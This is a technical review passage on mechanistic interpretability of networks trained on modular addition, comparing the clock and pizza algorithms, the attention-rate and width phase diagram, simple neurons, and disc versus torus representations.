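The second experiment used widths drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a width between 32 and 64 was as likely as one between 256 and 512. Every layer had four attention heads, each with a quarter of the network's width. Each layer also had four ReLU neurons per unit of width, or 128 neurons at width 32 and 2,048 at width 512.

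Training used AdamW, a common version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 2. These settings shrink every weight by 0.2% at each step, so a weight that doesn't help reduce the loss halves in about 350 steps. Each run lasted 20,000 epochs, with one step per epoch on the whole training set, which contained 80% of the pairs. The main plots include only runs that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs and had circular embeddings.

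### Where the pizza gives way to the clock

At width 128, the remaining networks were mostly pizzas at low attention rates and clocks at high ones, with a clear transition in both metrics. Most had either low gradient symmetricity or low distance irrelevance, so the two algorithms accounted for most of the circular networks.

When width also varied, an almost straight line separated the two algorithms on a plot of width against attention rate. The boundary moved to higher attention rates as width increased, so at the same attention rate a narrow network could learn the clock algorithm and a wide one the pizza algorithm.

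Zhong and colleagues explain both results by the balance between attention and the linear layers. A high attention rate gives more weight to attention, which can compute the products the clock algorithm needs, while a low rate gives more weight to the linear layers and ReLUs, which are enough for the pizza algorithm. Greater width shifts the balance towards the linear layers because they work on longer vectors, while each attention weight is still a single number.

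In this task, a head's two weights add up to 1 before any mixing with J, so each head supplies one free number per input pair. From width 32 to width 512, the four heads still supply only four such numbers, while the number of ReLU neurons grows sixteenfold.

The count makes the explanation plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. Increasing the width enlarged the embeddings, heads and ReLU layer together, while the number of heads stayed at four. If the cause is the shortage of attention weights, adding heads in proportion to width should keep the boundary level. If the cause is the number of neurons, widening only the ReLU layer should move the boundary. Zhong and colleagues reported neither test.

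The transition still appeared when they replaced ReLU with the smoother GeLU, added an equals sign as a third token, or gave the two inputs separate embedding tables. With separate tables, the circles in the two tables often lined up, although the architecture doesn't force them to.

### How firm the boundary is

Each point in the plots is a training run, placed by its attention rate and width. The boundary lines come from logistic regression, which here finds the straight line that best separates two classes of runs. One line separates runs with gradient symmetricity above 98% from the rest, and another separates runs with distance irrelevance below 0.6 from the rest.

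Logistic regression on two variables always fits a straight line, even when the true boundary is curved, so the fitted lines are not evidence that the boundary is straight. That evidence has to come from how the runs scatter around the lines. Whether the boundary is straight also depends on the scale, because a line that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of width is curved when plotted against width.

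The cut-offs affect where the lines fall. A network with gradient symmetricity of 90% is much closer to Model A than to Model B, but it fails the 98% test and so falls on the clock side of the first line. That line marks where networks stop being almost perfectly symmetric, which may be well before they become clocks. The cut-off for distance irrelevance favours classifying networks as pizzas, since 0.6 lies inside the range that Zhong and colleagues call typical of clocks. Other cut-offs might well preserve the effect of width, but they would change the attention rate at which networks of a given width switch.

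A yes-or-no classification also hides intermediate networks. Zhong and colleagues describe the transitions as sharp in their introduction, but later call the change continuous and suggest that there may be hybrid networks, in which some circles use the clock algorithm and others use the pizza algorithm. Such a network could have intermediate values on both metrics. Isolating each circle of a network near the boundary and fitting both formulas to it could test this idea, but they leave hybrids as a possibility.

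### The attention rate changes two things at once

Ordinary attention weights add up to 1, but a row of J is two ones and adds up to 2. A row of the mixed matrix M′ therefore adds up to 2 − α. Lowering α makes the weights depend less on the tokens and at the same time makes their total larger:

| α | Possible weight on one token | Total of the two weights | Adjustable part as a share of the total |
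|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 to 1 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 1.75 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Describing a low attention rate simply as weak attention is therefore misleading. With the same learned matrices, the attention step adds more to the network's internal vector at α = 0 than at α = 1, but it adds a sum with fixed weights. The larger total could affect the classification directly, because the second token also reaches the ReLU layer by its own path (the separate x₂ in the formula for y). When attention adds more, that path counts for less and the two tokens' contributions become more alike, which raises gradient symmetricity. The experiments can't separate this effect from the loss of adaptivity.

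Training can undo some of the change in total by scaling down the heads' learned matrices. If it undid all of the change, only the last column of the table would matter. The attention rate would then be a distorted measure of adaptivity, because α = 0.5 would leave a third of the adaptivity rather than half. The network would still switch from pizza to clock, but a boundary that was straight in α would be curved in adaptivity.

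Some evidence suggests that the larger total does not produce the pizza algorithm. With an equals sign as a third token, each row adds up to 3 − 2α, which reaches 3 at α = 0, yet the results were very similar. The answer is then read at the equals sign, so neither input has a separate path. Replacing J with J/2 in the original two-token set-up would be a cleaner test, because every row would then add up to 1 at every attention rate.

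### A pizza with ordinary attention

If the boundary keeps rising with width, it should eventually reach α = 1, and wider networks should then learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training transformers with α = 1 and a width of 1,024, twice the largest width in their main experiments. After several tries they obtained a circular network with distance irrelevance of 0.156 and gradient symmetricity of 0.995, almost the same as Model A's.

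This result supports the claim about width, because the researchers used their diagram to decide where to look for the network. It also shows that a pizza does not require attention weights that add up to more than 1, since at α = 1 they add up to exactly 1. Ordinary attention therefore does not always lead to a clock. Even at smaller widths, the separation does not always hold throughout training, since a pizza-like pattern appeared early in one ordinary-attention network and then faded.

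But it is a single network, and Zhong and colleagues don't say how many tries it took or describe the networks they passed over. Those networks would have little bearing on the boundary if most were non-circular, but if most were clocks, then the clock was still the usual outcome at this width and the boundary had not yet reached α = 1. The experiment therefore shows that a wide transformer with ordinary attention can learn a pizza, but not how often it does.

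### Networks without clear circles

The phase diagram leaves out most of the networks that learned to add. To decide which ones to keep, Zhong and colleagues defined a score called circularity, which uses the four directions in which a network's embeddings vary most. Along one direction, the 59 tokens have values v₀ to v₅₈. The share of their variation that a single wave can explain is

max over k of 2·|Σ_j v_j·e^(2πijk/p)|² / (p·Σ_j v_j²)

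where j runs over the tokens, i is the square root of −1, and the sum inside the bars measures how closely the values follow a wave of frequency k. Circularity is the average of this share over the four directions. Model A and Model B both score about 99.8%, and the cut-off is 99.5%. This is strict. If three directions are perfect waves and the fourth is 97% a wave, the average is 99.25% and the network fails.

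Deeper networks passed much less often than one-layer transformers:

| Layers | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Some of the rejected networks may still compute with circles. When two circles are almost the same size, the directions of greatest variation are not unique, and the analysis can return directions that mix the two frequencies. A direction that is 90% one wave and 10% another scores only 0.9, even if both circles are perfect. This mixing is unlikely to explain every failure, because Zhong and colleagues also show an embedding whose main direction looks like a straight line once the tokens are reordered. They left the algorithms of the non-circular networks for later work.

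These exclusions limit what the diagram can predict. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates, so someone who knows only that a one-layer transformer has width 128 and α = 0.1 can predict at most that it will learn the pizza algorithm if its embeddings turn out circular. The filter could also distort the boundary if networks fail the test more often in some parts of the diagram than in others. The pattern was noisier when the researchers plotted all the accurate one-layer networks, circular or not.

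### Adding embeddings and concatenating them

Zhong and colleagues also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs and have no attention. These networks had embeddings and hidden layers of 256 dimensions and no markers for token position. They differed in how they combined the two embeddings and in how many ReLU steps followed:

| Combination of the embeddings | ReLU steps | Result |
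|---|---|---|
| Added | 1 | Less pizza-like than the networks with two steps |
| Added | 2 | Lower distance irrelevance, more often circular |
| Each passed through the same linear layer, then added | 2 | Very similar to the previous row |
| Concatenated | 1 | Very high distance irrelevance, more often non-circular |

The second and third rows match closely, as expected, because passing each embedding through a linear layer and then adding gives the same result as adding first, except that the layer's constant is added twice.

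The difference between one ReLU step and two is harder to explain. In a two-step pizza network that the researchers analyzed, the second ReLU did almost nothing, because nearly all its inputs were positive. Removing that ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. The extra step therefore amounted to one more matrix, and a matrix of this size doesn't let a network compute anything new, since two matrices in a row can be multiplied into one. If the other two-step networks worked the same way, the extra layer made them more pizza-like by changing how they trained.

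Concatenation places the two vectors end to end, so the first linear layer receives 512 numbers and can treat the two inputs differently. The resulting networks had no attention with which to multiply the embeddings, yet their correct logits depended very little on a − b, as in a clock. After circle isolation, the logits of one circular example looked similar to a clock's but not identical. High distance irrelevance is therefore not enough to show that a network multiplies its embeddings in attention. A ReLU layer can also produce it when its neurons have separate phases for the two inputs, as in the idealised networks of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*.

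The adding networks used the same embedding table for both inputs, which forces them to treat a and b alike. Zhong and colleagues also tested a variant that helps locate the cause, a one-step adding network with a separate table for each input. This network could compute everything the concatenating network could, because in both designs each neuron can receive any function of a plus any function of b. But its results were roughly the same as with a shared table, and very different from those with concatenation.

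Zhong and colleagues took the contrast between adding and concatenating as a sign that inductive biases matter, meaning the tendencies of an architecture and its training to lead to some solutions rather than others. Attention and width can't explain this contrast, since these networks all have the same width and no attention.

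## The view that the networks all run one algorithm

A network can produce clock-like logits without attention, as the concatenating MLP does. McCracken and colleagues went further and argued that one algorithm accounts for all of these networks. In doing so, they defended the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar data reach similar internal solutions whatever their architecture or random initialization. The clock and the pizza had been a leading counterexample to it.

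The first paper claims only that the networks share an abstract algorithm. It allows that clocks and pizzas may implement that algorithm differently, as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a December 2025 paper by an overlapping group of researchers, goes further, arguing that networks with constant and ordinary attention also arrange their input pairs in the same geometric shape, and that the clock does not arise naturally in trained networks.

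### Simple neurons

Both papers start from the simple neuron. Before its ReLU, a simple neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, at one frequency:

cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)

The two phases, φ_a and φ_b, determine where each wave peaks, so each neuron has a preferred value of a and a preferred value of b. The neuron's output weights form a third wave that has the same frequency and peaks at the sum of the two preferred values.

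On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, a neuron that prefers a = 10 and b = 3 has output weights that peak at 1. It receives 2, the maximum, for 10 + 3, and 1.73 for 11 + 2, which also gives 1. For 9 + 3 it receives 1.87 and still raises the output for 1 the most, although the answer is 12. For 4 + 9, which also gives 1, it receives −2, so the ReLU outputs zero. A single neuron therefore indicates the answer only roughly, and the network needs others with different preferred values to correct it.

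The neurons that Yip and colleagues found in constant-attention networks are simple neurons whose two phases are equal. When φ_a = φ_b, the sum above reduces to their formula, apart from scale, and the doubled phase on the output side is the sum of the two input phases. So the pizza's neurons already fitted the description, and the new claim is that the clock's neurons fit it too.

McCracken and colleagues compared neurons at different frequencies by reordering the inputs. For example, at frequency 17 modulo 59, listing the inputs in their order around the circle (0, 7, 14, 21, ...) turns a wave with 17 peaks into a wave with one. After this reordering, a neuron from an MLP, one from Model A and one from Model B all showed the same single-peaked wave.

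They then tested the description on a much larger scale by training one-layer networks on addition modulo 59: 500 MLPs, 500 constant-attention transformers and 500 ordinary transformers at each of four sizes, from 512 to 16,384 neurons. A single frequency fitted most neurons well. Neurons in the smaller layers often had a weak second frequency, which faded in larger layers.

For deeper networks, they varied the learning rate and weight decay, trained ten networks at each setting, and replaced the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves. A setting passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy, and many settings passed. Separate waves in a and b were enough at every layer of the MLPs but only at the first layer of the transformers, whose later layers also needed waves in a + b.

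Other researchers have since found similar neurons in simpler networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a two-layer network settled on a single frequency, and that its input phases determined its output phase. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 512 neurons did the same and together covered all 11 available frequencies. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on a single frequency.

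McCracken and colleagues' networks also include exceptions. About a quarter of their runs modulo 91 contained neurons that mix several related frequencies. In one network they examined, deleting a whole group of such neurons hardly changed the accuracy.

### Approximate cosets and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

A network still has to combine many rough clues about the answer into one exact answer. McCracken and colleagues compare this step to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under that theorem, if a modulus is a product of whole numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the remainders after division by each of those numbers determine the answer.

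We can find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from its remainders after division by 3 and 4, whose product is 12. The remainder after division by 3 is 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. The remainder after division by 4 is also 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder. A wave can pick out a coset exactly. For example, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three hours on this clock, so it has the same height at 1, 4, 7 and 10.

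The prime modulus 59 has no such factors, so no wave repeats before it passes through all 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 17, neighboring numbers in the set are seven apart, so the approximate coset around 6 includes 13, 20 and 27 on one side and 58, 51 and 44 on the other.

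We can see how approximate cosets fix an answer with Model A's three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 15 (equivalent to 44). For 20 + 45 = 6, the table lists the candidates within five steps of the right answer on each circle, which are those that score above 0.85 out of 1:

| Frequency | Step | Candidates within five steps of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 6, 13, 20, 27, 30, 34, 37, 41, 44, 51, 58 |
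| 3 | 20 | 5, 6, 7, 24, 25, 26, 27, 44, 45, 46, 47 |
| 15 | 4 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 45, 49, 53, 57 |

Frequencies 17 and 3 together leave 6, 27 and 44 as candidates, and frequency 15 rules out 27 and 44. A network adds up each candidate's scores rather than eliminating candidates in turn. Candidate 27 scores 0.95 at frequency 17 and 0.91 at frequency 3 but −0.53 at frequency 15, for a total of 1.33, whereas candidate 6 has a total of 3.

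The proposed algorithm is the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. A network uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, simple neurons mark an approximate coset around the answer, and the network adds the results. McCracken and colleagues proved that simple neurons respond only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers respond on combinations of them. They acknowledge that the result for simple neurons holds for any neuron with a wave-shaped input, so the support for their account comes from the fitted waves, not the proof.

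They also looked for the pattern in Models A and B. They grouped the neurons by frequency and added up what each group contributed to each logit. In both models, the groups supported approximate cosets that overlapped at the answer. In Model A, for example, neurons at frequency 15 that responded strongly to one input also responded strongly to inputs four away. They made this comparison by eye, on only one network of each kind.

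Composite moduli give mixed evidence for the analogy. With modulus 66, every architecture favoured frequencies that pick out exact cosets, and networks that used frequency 22 or 33 needed fewer neurons for that frequency. With modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, 100,000 MLPs used all the frequencies about equally often, much as they did with the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to find the factors, and this result led them to the approximate version.

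The networks trained on addition modulo 91 did tend to avoid certain combinations of frequencies. For example, a network that used frequency 2 was less likely to also use 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the theorem's condition that the factors share no divisor, because related frequencies would raise the scores of the same wrong answers. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to networks that add several numbers side by side, each modulo the same prime, and describes a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem in them.

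### How many frequencies are enough

Exact cosets need few frequencies, because a number n has at most about log n factors. McCracken and colleagues argued that approximate cosets need about as few. They modelled the score of each candidate c as a sum of m waves cos(2πk(c − a − b)/n) at randomly chosen frequencies, so the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

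m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Setting ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156 reduces this to m > ln n. Five frequencies are then enough for n = 59, and nine for n = 4,999. The derivation approximates each wave with a parabola near its peak, so the formula is only an estimate.

The logarithmic curves mentioned earlier came from MLPs with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues add in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the curves for constant and ordinary attention have nearly the same constants.

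This agreement shows that the two kinds of transformer combine their frequencies in a similar way. The formula takes each frequency's wave as given, so the agreement can't show that they compute those waves in the same way. A network of pure clocks would also need about log n frequencies.

The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its architecture. An MLP with one hidden layer and no embedding table uses nearly all of the n/2 available frequencies. Adding an embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

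McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for embeddings that don't look circular. In an MLP trained modulo 91, they plotted pairs of the directions in which the embeddings vary most. When both directions had the same frequency, the inputs formed a circle. When the frequencies differed, the inputs formed a looping curve, even though the network contained ordinary circles. This explains the odd shapes in some plots, but probably not why most of Zhong and colleagues' networks failed their circularity test. That test checks one direction at a time, so a looping curve made of two pure waves would pass.

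### The disc and the torus

Two networks could both combine approximate cosets and still represent the pair (a, b) differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* addresses this possibility with a theorem about the inputs to all the simple neurons at one frequency, taken together.

Suppose first that every neuron has equal phases, φ_a = φ_b = φ. The angle-addition identity turns its input into

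cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The two bracketed terms are the same for every neuron at that frequency and only φ changes, so each neuron receives a different mixture of the same two numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of the vector sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the midpoint used in the pizza algorithm. Across all input pairs, the sums fill a two-dimensional disc.

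If the phases are independent, the sines and cosines no longer combine. The neurons receive mixtures of four numbers:

(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

These coordinates give the position of a on one circle and the position of b on another. Since the two positions are independent, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four-dimensional space.

The disc is a projection of the torus, because adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives the vector sum. This projection loses information. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 give the torus point (0.5, −0.866, −0.5, 0.866), while 9 and 3 give (0, −1, 0, 1), and both points become (0, 0) on the disc. This loss causes the pizza algorithm's problem with antipodal pairs, which a network that keeps the torus avoids.

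The clock's angle sum cannot appear among these inputs, because it depends on a + b alone and no mixture of separate waves in a and b does. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally, based on this argument and on tests of whether real neurons meet the theorem's assumptions about phases.

The paper hypothesizes that all these networks approximate one map from the torus to the circle. The clock's pair of identities defines this map, which takes the positions of a and b to the position of a + b. In this account, concatenating MLPs start from the whole torus, while adding MLPs and transformers pass through the disc first. Any network that adds correctly must carry out this map, so the claim that they share a method depends on the shapes of the representations between input and output.

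### The shapes inside Models A and B

The 2023 models are a direct test, since Model B was the original example of a clock in the comparison. The researchers downloaded the published weights of both models, took all the neurons at one frequency, and recorded what they received for each of the 3,481 pairs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most:

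| Network | Frequency | Share of variance | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding MLP | 27 | Over 99% in two components | Disc |
| Model A (pizza) | 17 | Over 99% in two components | Disc |
| Model B (clock) | 21 | Over 99% in two components | Disc |
| Concatenating MLP | 22 | About 25% in each of four components | Torus |

The 99% alone would not rule out a clock, because a clock's circle is also two-dimensional. But a clock would put all 59 pairs with the same answer at one point on a circle, whereas Model B's pairs filled a disc like Model A's.

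The disc also shows that the neurons' two phases were close to equal. If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle g, the disc's coordinates account for cos²(g/2) of the variation in its input. A gap of only about 11° would reduce that share to 99%.

The researchers next added up the outputs of all the neurons at one frequency, after the ReLU. In the adding MLP and both 2023 models, the total was largest when a and b were close together on the circle and fell as they moved apart. In the concatenating MLP, the total barely changed with distance. The researchers infer that the logits of all three disc networks must depend on a − b, a dependence that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza algorithm.

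For Model B, the inference conflicts with a direct measurement by Zhong and colleagues, who found no such pattern in its correct logits. Some later step may even out the neurons' contributions, or the attention output may do so, since it can reach the logits without passing through the neurons. The disc is strong evidence about what Model B's neurons receive at that frequency, but it doesn't explain how the whole model avoids the pizza's weak pairs.

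### Phases in 703 networks of each kind

To find out whether Models A and B were typical, the researchers trained 703 one-layer networks of each of the four kinds on addition modulo 59. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that produced the largest output. A neuron with equal phases peaks when a = b, so its pair lies on the diagonal of the 59 × 59 table. They repeated the analysis with each neuron's average response position, which is less sensitive to noise.

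The adding MLPs peaked on the diagonal. Both kinds of transformer spread modestly to either side of it, and the concatenating MLPs spread widely over the table.

To compare these patterns, the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more similar points are within each of two samples than between them. It is zero when the distributions match. The distance between the constant-attention and ordinary-attention transformers was 0.034 (the paper also gives 0.024 for the same comparison). The distance from the concatenating MLPs was 0.199 for constant attention and 0.172 for ordinary attention. The small difference between the transformers was still too large to be chance, so the distributions of their phases are very similar but not identical.

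According to the 2023 diagram, networks of this width with ordinary attention should mostly learn clocks, so these networks are a reasonable place to look for them. But the new networks were trained with different settings from the 2023 ones, including a different optimiser and form of weight decay. They also covered only the two ends of the attention-rate scale, at a single width, so they can't show what happens along the boundary that Zhong and colleagues drew.

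### Counting holes layer by layer

For deeper networks, the researchers compared shapes by their Betti numbers, which stay the same when a shape stretches or bends. The first counts separate pieces, the second counts loops and the third counts enclosed hollows:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A trained network gives only scattered points, so a program has to join nearby points and check which holes persist as the joining distance grows. The analysis covered networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random seeds for each model.

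In the first layer, the adding MLPs and the transformers, with either ordinary or constant attention, mostly had discs, and the concatenating MLPs had tori. From the second layer on, the adding MLPs and transformers had discs or circles, while the concatenating MLPs changed directly from tori to circles. The ordinary-attention transformers kept fewer discs in their later layers than the constant-attention ones, but the two were otherwise nearly identical.

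A clock that finished its multiplication in attention would have shown a circle in the first layer, so these results are evidence against that version of the clock. They are less precise than the phase measurements, because any solid blob has the same Betti numbers as a disc. The method can also miss a small hole. The researchers checked some of the apparent discs in the logits by hand, and each was a ring with a small hole.

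### The 2023 metrics measured again

If transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention learn the same algorithm, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance should not separate them. The researchers recomputed both metrics, using every triple for gradient symmetricity instead of a random sample. Neither metric could always separate the two kinds of transformer, because of the overlap mentioned earlier.

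The adding and concatenating MLPs scored at nearly opposite extremes on the metrics, although neither has attention. The paper concludes that the metrics detect whether a neuron's two phases differ. For gradient symmetricity, this follows from the formula for a simple neuron. The gradients of the neuron's input with respect to the two circular embeddings point in directions set by φ_a and φ_b, so their similarity is cos(φ_a − φ_b). This similarity is 1 when the phases are equal and averages 0 when they are independent.

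The overlap doesn't mean that the transformers scored alike, however. The maximum mean discrepancies between the four kinds of network were:

| Comparison | Peak positions | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding MLP and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding MLP and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
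| Constant attention and concatenating MLP | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenating MLP | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

In every column of the table, the transformers are closer to each other than to either MLP. The paper calls the distance between them small on both metrics, but its table labels the 0.775 for gradient symmetricity a "very strong difference". Only the 0.208 for distance irrelevance fits the claim reasonably well. Gradient symmetricity still carries information about which kind of attention a network has, even if it can't classify every network.

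The second and third rows also fit poorly with the claim that the transformers work almost like adding MLPs. In the appendix, the researchers themselves conclude from these metrics that the transformers are "far from vector addition". The second token's separate path around attention may explain part of the gap, because it lets a neuron weight a and b slightly differently even when attention is constant. The first layer can then look very much like a disc even though the gradients through the whole network are clearly unequal.

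### Attention as a weak nonlinearity

Ordinary attention did change the neurons in one way. Some first-layer neurons received a wave in a + b as well as the usual waves in a and b, all at the same frequency. Constant attention can't produce that extra wave, which is the kind of term the clock computes. The wave appeared in the summed outputs as faint patches away from the diagonal, and only in the ordinary-attention model.

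They conclude that these networks use attention as a weak nonlinear layer. The attention weights follow an S-shaped curve, which they think bends too gently to give every neuron a term in a + b. Stronger a + b terms appear after the ReLU, in the second and third layers. McCracken and colleagues' fits are consistent with this, since separate waves in a and b best described first-layer neurons in transformers across their training settings.

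Nanda and colleagues described most neurons in their one-layer transformer as multipliers, based on fits to the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs instead, which could explain why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. A ReLU applied to a sum of two waves produces products of those waves, so a neuron can receive a sum and still output something close to a product.

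Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore place both patterns in both kinds of transformer, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still uses the older description, in which the standard transformer runs the clock, with attention and the ReLU layer together combining the sines and cosines. This description does not specify how much of the multiplication each layer does, which is where the 2023 and 2025 accounts differ.

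## What would make two networks' algorithms the same

The dispute over clock and pizza is partly about what "algorithm" means. In the 2023 papers by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, an algorithm is what a network does with one frequency. McCracken and colleagues (2025) define it as the whole network's strategy, including how the network combines its frequencies. Two networks could therefore run different algorithms by the first definition and the same algorithm by the second, even if everyone agreed on every measurement.

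### Four levels of sameness

Two networks can be alike in their answers, their logits, their internal representations or the abstract procedure they follow. The verdict on clock and pizza changes with the level:

| Level | What the networks must share | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The highest logit on every pair | Same |
| Logits | The pattern of scores, apart from scale and choice of frequencies | Different as formulas, but trained networks fall between them |
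| Internal representations | The shape in which a layer holds the input pairs | Different as formulas, but Models A and B match at the frequencies examined |
| Abstract procedure | The same steps, whatever the details of each | Same if "combine a and b" is one step; different if the step must specify multiplying or averaging |

Zhong and colleagues' two metrics and circle isolation all use logits, and none of them measures what happens between the embeddings and the logits. Zhong and colleagues did trace the steps through the weights of a pizza network without attention, but for the clock they relied on the earlier account by Nanda and colleagues.

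*On the geometry and topology of representations* compares networks' algorithms by their internal representations, while McCracken and colleagues compare them by the abstract procedure. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues relate their claim to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical form of that procedure. They place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the level of the problem, so their claim can be true even if clock and pizza are different procedures.

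Two networks that match at one level may not match at another. Identical logits guarantee identical answers, but Models A and B both represent input pairs as points in a disc and still produce different patterns of correct logits.

The level at which we compare networks also determines what we can predict. If clock and pizza are the same at that level, there is no difference to predict. At the level of logits, we could predict the value of distance irrelevance. At the level of representations, we could predict how far apart the neurons' two phases will be, or the strength of the wave in a + b that attention will add. All of these are matters of degree, so predicting "clock" or "pizza" also requires a cut-off.

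### The assumption behind the theorem

The theorem about the disc and the torus covers only simple neurons, whose inputs can't contain the clock's wave in a + b, so it excludes the clock by assumption. *On the geometry and topology of representations* acknowledges this, and argues that trained networks meet the theorem's assumptions with overwhelming probability. The argument against the clock therefore depends on how well the simple-neuron form fits the neurons in trained networks.

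The phase measurements on 703 networks of each kind can't establish this fit. The researchers found the activations too noisy for reliable wave-fitting, so they assumed the simple form when they read off each neuron's phases. Judged by its peak alone, a neuron that mostly receives the clock's wave could pass for a pizza neuron. Suppose that a neuron on the 12-hour clock receives

0.9·cos(w(a + b − 2)) + 0.1·(cos(w(a − 1)) + cos(w(b − 1)))

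The clock's wave accounts for about 98% of the variation in this input. But the neuron receives 1.10 for 1 + 1, 1.07 for 2 + 12 and 0.90 for 10 + 4, so its input peaks at a = b, as a pizza neuron's would.

McCracken and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the first layer simple waves explain. They describe the share as very high at every depth and found that it rose with width in one-layer networks, but they give the values only in plots. Their replacement test, in which many networks kept 100% accuracy, is more informative. However, if the right answer scores well above the others, a network can lose a modest a + b wave without making a mistake. The change in loss would reveal smaller effects than accuracy does.

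The best evidence for the simple form in a supposed clock comes from Model B, because principal component analysis doesn't assume that form. Over all 3,481 pairs, a wave in a + b is uncorrelated with the waves in a and b, so it would normally have two components of its own. At frequency 21, two components that form a disc explain over 99% of the variance, which leaves less than 1% for the clock's wave in a + b. This is strong evidence that attention had not finished the clock's multiplication before the ReLU layer, but it covers only one frequency in one network.

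### Differences in training settings

The new networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* also differ from the 2023 networks in how the researchers trained them:

| Setting | 2023 transformers | 2025, ordinary attention | 2025, constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.00025 |
| Weight decay | 2 | 0.000025 | 0.000001 |
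| Share of pairs used for training | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Pairs per training step | All, about 2,785 | 59 | 59 |

The weight-decay figures can't be compared directly, because Adam, unlike AdamW, rescales weight decay along with the rest of the gradient. Even so, the 2025 networks were trained with far weaker pressure toward small weights.

This difference might explain why the 2023 metrics overlapped when the researchers measured them again. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01, and the accompanying pizzas in their constant-attention network made its complete logits look like a clock's. If accompanying pizzas also remained in the 2025 constant-attention networks, they would raise distance irrelevance toward the values for ordinary attention. The overlap would then reflect weak weight decay and provide little evidence about whether the two kinds of transformer combine their embeddings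 in the same way. Retraining the networks with AdamW and a weight decay of 2 would test this.

The two kinds of 2025 transformer also differed threefold in learning rate and 25-fold in the penalty, so we can't attribute any remaining difference between them to attention alone.

In their wider search, McCracken and colleagues tried ten learning rates and many penalties, but no penalty above 0.001, so the search doesn't cover the settings Zhong and colleagues used in 2023. The disc result is better supported, since it also holds for Models A and B, which Zhong and colleagues trained under those original settings.

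### What a clock-like score shows

The two-algorithm case also has a weakness, because neither metric can confirm that a network uses the clock algorithm. Low gradient symmetricity shows only that the logits respond differently to the two embeddings, and high distance irrelevance shows only that the correct logits don't depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues fitted both formulas to Model A's isolated circles, but they report no such fit for Model B.

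Networks can also produce clock-like logits without taking the clock's steps, as the concatenating MLPs and Yip and colleagues' constant-attention network do.

The phase diagram shows that networks change with attention and width. Its boundary line alone can't show that there are two kinds of network, because both metrics are continuous and the researchers chose the cut-offs. Two clusters of scores with few networks between them would be better evidence. Most circular networks did resemble one type or the other, but hybrids remain possible.

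Models A and B still behave differently after circle isolation, and anyone who claims that both run the same algorithm, down to the details, has to explain why.

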